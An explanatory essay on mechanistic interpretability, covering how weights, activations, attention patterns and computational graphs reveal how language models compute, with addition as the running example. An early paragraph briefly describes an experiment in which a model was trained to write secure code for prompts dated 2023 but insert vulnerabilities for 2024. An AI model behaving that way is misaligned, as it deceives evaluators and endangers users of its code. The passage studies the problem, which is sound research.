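# Evidence from inside AI systems: what weights, activations, attention patterns and computational graphs show about how a model computes

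## Weights, activations, attention patterns and computational graphs as data

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose these operations and the training method. Training then sets the billions of numbers that the output depends on, without any record of what each number is for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct the steps a network takes to reach an answer by recording its intermediate computations and altering some of them to see what happens.

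A model that always adds two numbers correctly might look up stored sums, or it might carry out a procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying the one. Both methods would produce the same answers, so behavioural evidence, which comes only from a system's inputs and outputs, can't show which method the model uses. That requires process-level evidence, which comes from inside the system and concerns the steps by which it turns inputs into outputs.

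Behavioural evidence narrows the possible explanations of how a model computes. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so a model could easily have stored all their sums. Numbers of up to six digits make about a trillion pairs, more than any training text is likely to contain, so a model that adds those reliably must be computing something. Failures also provide evidence. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models adept at ordinary addition did badly when the digits became unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A+B and B+A, which is hard to reconcile with a general procedure for adding. But a model could compute sums in many ways, and testers can only try a finite sample of inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code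 when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed the vulnerabilities.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a test covering every possible input would not settle whether a machine is intelligent. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by lookup alone. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a large and clever team could in principle list every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and store the list in the machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three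 sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for the full hour without a foolish reply, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every clever remark it prints.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on the processing that produces it. His argument rules out certain kinds of processing, most plainly pure lookup, but it does not require an intelligent system to work the way people do. His paper also describes Martians who behave like humans but process information quite differently, and he counts them as intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This disagreement over the word "intelligent" hardly matters for the question about addition, because how a model adds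 is a question about process either way.

A language model is not literally Block's machine either. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that LLMs produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only so much. The more serious doubt, in their view, is that LLMs may do well only on inputs close enough to their training examples. That is again a claim about process, so testing it properly means looking at what happens between input and output.

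### One prompt through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, and a prompt as short as "36+59=" is enough to show their parts. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the tokens here are "36", "+", "59" and "=". For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of perhaps several thousand numbers, in a table. The table consists of weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the network transforms its inputs. The four vectors are activations, the numbers the model computes while processing this particular input. They are also the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

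A stack of layers follows, each with an attention step and then a feed-forward step. The attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has weight matrices that turn the residual vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "=", the head compares the query there with the keys at "=" and at all earlier positions, and converts the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one. In symbols,

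$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where Q and K hold the queries and keys for all positions, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of each query, and softmax is the function that turns any list of scores into positive proportions. The grid A is the attention pattern. Here it has four rows and four columns, with zeros wherever a token would have to draw on a later one. If the row for "=" read 0.45, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10 (invented figures), the head would be taking most of its material from the two numbers. It mixes the value vectors in those proportions, passes the mixture through one more weight matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "=".

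Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Before the first attention step, the vector at "=" contains no information about 36 or 59, so the model can't combine the two numbers until a head has brought information about them to the same position.

The feed-forward step, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer set negative values to zero). It multiplies the result by a second matrix to get another update for the residual stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron.

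Since every step adds to the stream and none overwrites it, the state after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the set of starting vectors and $h'_k$ is the stream partway through layer k, after attention and before the feed-forward step. The formula, from Barez and colleagues, leaves out a rescaling operation that researchers can mostly absorb into neighbouring weights. The sum lets researchers ask how much each component contributed. Each component takes as input the total of all earlier components' outputs, so the computational graph has an edge from each component to every later one. A 32-layer model has 66 nodes and 2,145 edges if the input, the output, each attention step and each feed-forward step count as one node each. Splitting the attention steps into heads adds more. A circuit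 is a part of this graph that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "=" by a final weight matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If "95" has the highest probability and the program picks the most probable token, the answer is 95. For a longer answer, the program appends the new token to the prompt and runs the network again.

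| Kind of data | What there is to record for "36+59=" | Does it change with the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The token table, the matrices in every head and feed-forward step, the output matrix | No |
| Activations | The residual vector at each position after each step; the value of every neuron; the output scores | Yes |
| Attention patterns | One four-by-four grid of proportions for each head | Yes |
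| Computational graph | Which operations feed which, and estimates of how much each contributes | The connections do not; the contributions do |

Attention patterns are activations too, but researchers tend to study them separately because they are easy to plot and read. Even a short prompt produces a lot of data. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, a four-token prompt yields 1,024 attention patterns. If each residual vector has 4,096 entries, the residual stream alone holds 16,384 numbers after every layer.

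Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares understanding a neural network to working out what a piece of software does from its compiled code. The weights correspond to the compiled program, the activations to the contents of memory while it runs, and the architecture to the machine that runs it. A weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so researchers can't interpret it until they know what both activations represent, just as a reader can't interpret the line y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are. Researchers also have to work out how to divide the memory into variables, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This is possibly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

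### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation, which help relate a model's thousands of unlabelled numbers to the question of whether it looks up its sums. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) lists them as the problem that the system solves (the computational level), how it solves it (the algorithmic level), and how the solution is physically realised (the implementational level). *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of sorting, which could be implemented by Python code on a laptop or by a person sorting index cards by hand. For "36+59=", the computational-level description is just that the output should be the sum. Lookup and column-by-column carrying are rival accounts at the algorithmic level.

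Claims about cognition, such as claims that a model has beliefs or plans, also usually belong at the algorithmic level. A claim that a model plans is about the order and content of its steps, for instance that it settles on an end point first and then works towards it. Neither a list of correct outputs nor a description of the chips describes those steps. The exceptions mostly concern consciousness, because the physical system itself matters in some theories of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which is about assessing consciousness in AI, splits Marr's implementational level into three for this reason.

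The recorded data describe a model at a lower level than its algorithm. A value of 3.7 in some neuron of layer 17 can be called a carried digit only after someone shows that the network uses it as one. Weights and activations are not quite hardware, since the same weights can run on different chips, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Still, relative to a claim like "it carries the one", the numbers are implementation, and inferring the algorithm from them requires an argument.

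Research on addition shows that interpretations of a model's internals can be contested. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a circuit that explained most of several LLMs' behaviour on basic arithmetic, then examined its neurons one by one. Many implemented simple rules of thumb, such as becoming active when one of the numbers fell within a certain range, and an unordered combination of these rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The paper concluded that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a robust algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reached a quite different conclusion about three mid-sized LLMs. It found that their activations for numbers lie along a helix, a curve that winds around as the numbers rise. If one turn spans ten numbers, for example, all numbers with the same last digit share an angle.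 According to the paper, the models add by combining rotations, like moving a clock hand forward, which it calls a complex mathematical algorithm.

A model small enough to reverse-engineer completely can give clearer evidence of how it computes. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer on six-digit addition and worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model reused the inserted circuits for both operations. This is good evidence of the procedure the small model used, but that model was trained only on addition.

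The best-known case in a commercial model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied at the AI company Anthropic in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). An online review of the paper describes one of the model's features as a small lookup table that becomes active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and promotes outputs that end in 5. The feature would apply to both 36+59 and 136+2,459. Asking whether the model looks up answers or calculates them is probably too crude, because a procedure can use memorised answers. A schoolchild who adds in columns, for example, relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums. It is more useful to ask what the model stores and how it combines the stored pieces, but according to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified understanding of arithmetic in LLMs remains open.

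Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of level. Earlier researchers gave conflicting accounts of the circuits in networks that learn modular addition, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock face. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the different circuits implement the same solution at a more abstract level. The paper calls this solution an algorithm but also places it at Marr's computational level. The levels help identify what kind of explanation someone is offering, but the boundaries between them are not sharp.

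### Behaviour, information and use

Marr's levels sort explanations. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish three grades of evidence for an explanation: the model behaves a certain way, its activations carry certain information, and it uses that information. Their example is a test from developmental psychology in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is out, and the model has to say where he will look for it. The right answer is "blue", but a model could give it because the story was in its training data.

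Evidence of the second grade would come from a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from another model's activations. If a probe can predict where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is, then the activations distinguish the two, but the model may not use the distinction. Similarly, suppose a probe at the "=" position in an addition problem can predict whether the first number, 36, is odd. The model may need that fact to get the last digit right, or an attention head may simply have copied everything about "36" to that position, including whether it is odd.

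To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to intervene by changing an internal value and seeing how the output changes. If shifting the encoded belief from blue to green makes the model answer that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the encoded belief was probably helping to produce the answer. Millière and Buckner cite a case in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* reports experiments that replaced the activations for an operand in one sum with those from another sum. In the early and middle layers, this lowered the probability of the original answer, so the model draws on those activations there. The drop alone does not show how the model computes the sum, which could be by a rule of thumb, a rotation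 or carrying digits.

Evidence of use is the scarcest of the three. Van Duijn and colleagues found mostly behavioural studies for every capacity they reviewed, from linguistic understanding to self-knowledge, and almost nothing else for LLMs that act as agents. One reason is that interventions require access to the weights, which confines most outside researchers to small models and narrow tasks. Some developers run such experiments on their own frontier models, but other researchers may be unable to repeat them.

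## What can be observed in a network and not in a brain

A researcher who has a network's weights can observe far more of it than a neuroscientist can observe of any brain. Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the differences that made his work seem so much easier than a neuroscientist's. Most of his examples come from networks that process images, but nearly all of his points apply to language models too. He made a similar case in 2026 at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he argued partly that LLMs are easier to study than the brain, so researchers who can't understand LLMs probably can't understand the brain either.

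### Recordings

A program can save the value of every neuron in a network for as many inputs as a researcher chooses. Olah says it is not unusual to have every neuron's response to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, and a researcher can return later to the same neurons, which will not have changed. Neuroscientists can record from only some of an animal's neurons, with limited choice over which ones, and can present only a limited number of stimuli.

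Nobody knows exactly how many neurons a human brain contains. The usual figure of 86 billion comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024) calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that, with so small a sample, the average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second study used the same method on five elderly women's brains, and its data imply an average of 61 to 73 billion. Even if the average is only 61 billion, a recording of a million neurons would cover just one in 61,000.

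Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, wrote that most neural datasets covered hundreds of cells for tens of minutes. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a decade of major advances in recording at both larger and finer scales. Brain scans cover more of the brain but show less detail. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the average activity of a region, so it can't show what any single neuron is doing.

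### Wiring

The weights also give a complete wiring diagram, including the strength of every connection. The closest equivalent for a brain is a connectome, a map of all its neurons and the connections between them. Complete connectomes exist for only a few small animals, including the worm *C. elegans*, which has just over 300 neurons. The worm's mappers bought a giant computer around 1971, found it much too weak, and traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints, according to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*.

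The connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain came much later, published by a consortium in 2024. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published one that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. It covers about 160,000 neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. A map of a male fly followed in September 2026. It has 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, and it took about four years and contains more than 300 million connections, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. Researchers are now mapping the brain of a zebrafish larva, but a human connectome is still a long way off, according to the Portuguese-language article *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*.

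Even a complete connectome lacks some of the information in an artificial network's weights. Olah points out that it doesn't give the strength of each connection, or even whether the connection excites or inhibits the neuron at the other end. Jonas and Kording add that researchers would also need to know how each neuron turns its inputs into an output. In an artificial network, engineers wrote that rule.

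An image network also applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so Olah estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1, a well-known image network, have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in V1, an early visual area of the human brain. People can study 1,000 neurons one at a time. A transformer reuses its weights at every token position, but it still has too many neurons to study that way. A 32-layer model with 4,096 entries in its residual stream would have 524,288 neurons if each feed-forward step were four times as wide as the stream, a common ratio.

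### Interventions, copies and training history

Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on or off with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified cells. In a network, a researcher can set any neuron to any value or rewrite a single weight, then undo the change by reloading the original file. The network's other weights stay fixed during the experiment, whereas in a brain other regions may take over the work of a damaged one. Olah cites an experiment in which switching off certain neurons removed trees and windows from the images a network generated, and another that left a game-playing agent unable to see one kind of enemy without harming its other skills. In a third, researchers rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and inserted it into the model. Jonas and Kording discuss a similar, demanding standard for brains, under which researchers understand a region once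 they can describe it well enough to replace it with a synthetic part.

Researchers can also generate an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. They start with random noise, and a program adjusts it step by step to make the neuron more active. Whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the neuron's activity. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron probably responds to dogs' heads, and if only an eye appears, it probably responds to eyes. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by generating images that activate an artificial network trained to predict a real neuron's responses. Olah doubts that this works as well, because the image may contain things that activate the artificial network but not the real neuron.

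Copies of a network are identical, so different research groups can study the same neurons. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 as a car detector. If a neuroscientist finds an interesting neuron in a mouse, other laboratories can't examine it, and soon its discoverer can't either, because electrodes have to come out and animals die. Olah considers it a bonus that experiments on networks don't make animals suffer, though he thinks people should ask whether networks might themselves deserve moral consideration at some point.

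The way developers train networks gives researchers two advantages that Olah doesn't list. Developers can save the weights at intervals during training, and researchers can run the same test on each of these checkpoints to find out when a model began, say, to carry digits in addition. Neuroscientists can't go back and test an adult's brain as it was at age four. Researchers who know the training data can also check whether it contained the answers to a test, or train a new model without certain examples. Millière and Buckner describe a study of models whose training text always put the subject and verb next to each other. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences that separated the two by many words, so they can't have copied the agreement from similar sentences in training.

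### What brain researchers have instead

Neuroscientists start out knowing much more about what they are studying than researchers who study artificial networks. Human brains have the same main regions in roughly the same places, and many of those regions have counterparts in other species, so a finding about one brain helps with the next. Evolutionary biology and decades of psychological theory also rule out many of the ways a person might be doing a task. By contrast, if engineers train the same network architecture twice from different random starting weights, the neuron at a given position will generally do unrelated things in the two networks.

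Jonas and Kording note that specialists disagree about how to divide the brain into regions, and that neurons within one region can respond in very different ways. Researchers also don't know how much wiring varies between individuals, even among fruit flies. The New Indian Express reports that to find out, they will need many more than the two complete fly connectomes they have.

A bigger practical difficulty is access to the weights, which nearly everything on Olah's list requires. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish the weights of their main models, so outsiders see less of the inside of such a model than a neuroscientist sees of a mouse's brain. Many developers that do release weights keep the training data private.

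Full access to a network's numbers doesn't make them easy to interpret. Ba points out that biological neurons typically encode several concepts at once, which is also a familiar problem in artificial networks. He thinks neuroscience still lacks a theory of how computation produces intelligent behaviour, despite better recordings.

### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording tested how much unlimited access helps researchers understand a system by applying standard neuroscience methods to a device engineers already understand completely. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, in enough detail to simulate it exactly. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and recorded every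 transistor while each game started up.

A good explanation of how a microprocessor works already exists, and engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small internal stores. The part that adds consists of simpler adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested whether methods from neuroscience would lead to this explanation.

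One of the methods was to remove transistors one at a time and see whether each game would still start, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each mattered to only one or two of the games, but none of them is specific to Donkey Kong or any other game. They perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed while starting up and another didn't.

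Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular stimulus. They found a few with strong relationships of this kind and displayed five. None of the five had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The authors suspect that the relationship came from differences between stages of the game. The remaining methods also found patterns and missed how the chip works:

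| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Measuring correlations between transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, strong ones across the whole group | The simple interactions that produce both |
| Averaging activity over regions, as brain scans do | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products and say little about the flow of information |
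| Granger causality, which asks whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, where results collect | The accumulator's influence on the registers, in Pitfall |
| Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes an instruction |

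Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly from a processor to a brain. But many of the differences between the two should have made the chip easier to understand, because it is small and deterministic and has one kind of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. Their choice of behaviours is a more serious limitation, since even starting a game involves a great many operations. They say they might have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers can come closer to that with a language model by giving it a prompt like "36+59=", which requires one operation, then changing one digit and comparing the results.

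The study is therefore stronger evidence against collecting data and looking for patterns than against testing a specific hypothesis. Jonas and Kording thought a hypothesis about the right structure would be fairly easy to test, and suggested that researchers might succeed by looking specifically for an adder. Others take the result as support for studying behaviour first, which is the position of *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*.

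Artificial networks resemble brains more closely than a game console does, so they may be a better place to test these methods. Lindsay (2022) proposes using them this way in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Jonas and Kording could check their results against a complete account of the chip, but nobody has such an account of a large network. Small models that researchers have fully reverse-engineered, like the addition transformer of Quirke and colleagues, come closest to providing one.

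Some of the difficulties of studying brains also apply to networks. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites results showing that fully understanding a circuit can, in the worst case, require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With just 40 neurons, a researcher could switch off more than a trillion different subsets. The article also cites cases in which an intervention appeared to link a function to one part of a network, but the link was false.

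### Why internal evidence may count for more with language models

Neuroscientists and psychologists learn a lot from behaviour alone. A 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, offered an explanation for why researchers need internal evidence more when they study language models. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it according to how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. For people, cognitive science, neuroscience and evolutionary biology rule out many hypotheses before the test begins. Researchers also know a good deal about attention, motivation and memory limits, which affect scores even when the test isn't meant to measure them. They know much less about which methods an LLM might have learned, or how far its score depends on the wording of the prompt, how text is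 split into tokens, and the training data. The talk concluded that behaviour often can't decide between hypotheses about an LLM's methods, and that internal evidence sometimes can.

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose a model either adds two-digit numbers by a general procedure or looks up stored sums, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. It then passes an addition test. A model with the procedure would pass with probability 0.95, and a model with the stored sums would pass with probability 0.8, since most of the sums on the test probably appeared in its training data. The probability that it uses the procedure rises only slightly:

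$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.54$$

Next, a researcher changes an activation that seems to represent a carried digit and finds that the answer changes as the procedure predicts. Suppose this would happen with probability 0.8 if the model used the procedure and 0.1 if it used lookup. Then

$$\frac{0.543 \times 0.8}{0.543 \times 0.8 + 0.457 \times 0.1} \approx 0.90$$

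The internal test matters more because its expected result differs more between the two hypotheses. For a child, the behavioural test might have been enough. Hardly any child has memorised all the sums of two-digit numbers, so the probability of passing by lookup might be 0.05 instead of 0.8. With the same prior, a pass would then raise the probability of a general procedure to 0.95. Matching answers also do not establish a shared method, as *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) acknowledges about its own behavioural comparisons.

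Failures are also hard to interpret, because they may have nothing to do with the ability being tested. In the example, a failed addition test would lower the probability of a general procedure from 0.5 to 0.20. But if there is also a 40% chance that the test's format makes the model fail, whichever method it uses, a failure lowers the probability only to 0.45. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring such factors when a model fails a test.

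Behavioural tests are still useful. If the results were independent, passing about twelve more tests as weak as the first would give as much evidence as the internal test. But the results wouldn't be independent, because a model that has memorised one set of common sums has probably memorised the next set too. Passing a better-designed test, such as one that replaces the digits with unfamiliar symbols, would be stronger evidence of a general procedure, because stored sums would help much less.

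The example also assumes that the model uses either a general procedure or lookup. Nikankin and colleagues found that several LLMs instead did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. A researcher who hadn't considered that possibility could have become confident in the wrong answer.

The figure of 0.1 matters even more. It is the probability that the internal test gives a positive result when the model is using lookup. If it were 0.6, the final figure would be 0.61 instead of 0.90, and the internal test would add little. The transistors that tracked pixel brightness without controlling it show how easily an internal measurement can give a false positive.

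## Reading an algorithm from the weights

Recorded activations cover only the inputs that someone chose to run. Olah argues that the weights, however, are a finite description of what the network would do with any input. Researchers have read an algorithm from this description for a few very small networks. For larger networks, they have had to rewrite the description or train a different kind of network.

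### Two products that describe an attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices, but its behaviour depends on only two products of them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads in terms of these two products.

Let $x_i$ be the residual vector at position i, written as a column of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn it into a query, a key and a value, each of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns a vector of length $d_{\text{head}}$ back into one that fits the residual stream. When the head updates position i, the score for an earlier position j is the query at i multiplied by the key at j:

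$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

Scaling and softmax turn the scores into the proportions $A_{ij}$ of the attention pattern, and the head adds this vector to the residual stream at i:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

An attention head's query-key product $W_{QK}$ sets which positions the head draws on, and its output-value product $W_{OV}$ sets what the head copies from them. The separate matrices are not worth interpreting one at a time, because doubling every number in $W_Q$ and halving every number in $W_K$ would leave their product, and therefore the head's behavior, unchanged.

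In the first layer, $x_j$ is the vector for a token, plus a vector for its position in some models. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the vectors for tokens a and b, then $e_a^\top W_{QK}\, e_b$ is the part of the attention score that depends on which tokens they are. Multiplying $W_{OV}\, e_b$ by the model's final weight matrix shows which output tokens the head makes more likely, through the direct path to the output, when it attends to b. Researchers can calculate both for every pair of tokens without running the model. Olah notes that in transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward layers, researchers can describe all the operations in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. This also works for heads that act in sequence, such as induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

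### Addition by waves

The best-known algorithm that researchers have recovered from weights is for modular addition, an early result on a toy model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

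The model represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The token table stores the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which rise and fall like waves as a increases. To add a and b, the model needs the point at the angle w(a+b). Two trigonometric identities give its coordinates:

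$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The attention and feed-forward steps compute these. The last weight matrices then give every possible answer c a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A 12-hour clock makes the arithmetic easy to follow. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.866), and 6 is at 180 degrees, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give

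$$\cos = (-0.5)(-1) - (-0.866)(0) = 0.5, \qquad \sin = (-0.866)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.866$$

This is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, which is correct because 8 + 6 = 2 on a clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, while 1 and 3 each get 0.866 and 8 gets −1.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the closest wrong answers, which would score 0.998. The model therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each of which has different closest wrong answers. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, and an answer one too high would score about −2.

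Some of the evidence for this account comes from the weights alone. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers down into waves, to the token table. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were more than negligible, and later parts of the model used five of those. They also multiplied the two matrices that lead from the neurons to the output scores. Sines and cosines of the same five frequencies accounted for the resulting matrix with a remainder less than 0.55% of its size. We would not expect a table of memorised sums to have this structure.

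The weights show less directly that the model multiplies waves in the middle of its computation, so the team ran the model and found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed simple products of waves at a single frequency. The team also needed an experiment to justify multiplying the two output matrices, because this multiplication leaves out information that the residual stream carries around the feed-forward step. Blocking that route left the model's accuracy unchanged.

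They then tested the account with ablations, which remove or replace part of a computation. The table gives the model's loss, a measure of error that would be about 4.7 for random guessing.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' values with the matching wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in neuron activity that match the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
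| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Keeping only the waves slightly improves the model's performance, and removing them makes it fail completely. Together with the weights, this is very strong evidence about how the model adds.

Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to study earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the model memorised sums. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the wave algorithm, but its loss on new sums hardly changed. It started getting new sums right only after that, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who saw only the test results would have concluded that the model learned addition thousands of passes later than it did.

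However, the task was unusually easy to study, because the team could run every possible input, the model did only one thing, and its algorithm was mathematics they could recognise. The analysis still took a lot of manual work. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) has since reported the same method, trigonometric addition, in a different kind of network that generates images of the answers.

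### The clock and the pizza

Networks very similar to Nanda's often use a different method to add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), another early study of toy models, calls the method in Nanda's network the Clock algorithm and the alternative the Pizza algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm also puts numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. So does the midpoint between 9 and 5, though it is closer to the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1, directly opposite 7. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each total has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza, so the network can work out the answer from the line. The method fails for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre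 of the clock and lies on every line. That weakness may be one reason networks often run several imperfect copies of the algorithm at once.

Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other, and some networks learn more complicated solutions. Since both algorithms put numbers on circles, finding waves in the token table doesn't show which one a network uses. Inferring the algorithm from the architecture is also risky, because of these switches. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) assumes that its models use trigonometric identities because they have attention, and this needs checking.

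According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the more abstract solution common to both is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and combining the groups singles out the right one. But researchers still have to examine a particular network to learn whether it multiplies or averages.

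### Why large models are harder to read

Two matrices can be multiplied into one only if nothing nonlinear comes between them, and a feed-forward step has a nonlinear function between its two matrices. Suppose a neuron subtracts its second input from its first, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and passes it on with a weight of 3. If the inputs are 5 and 2, the neuron contributes 9. If they are 2 and 5, it contributes nothing, and small changes to either input make no difference. Multiplying the weights together would give the right answer in the first case but −9 in the second. A large model has many thousands of these neurons in successive layers, so the effect of a weight in an early layer depends on which later neurons are active.

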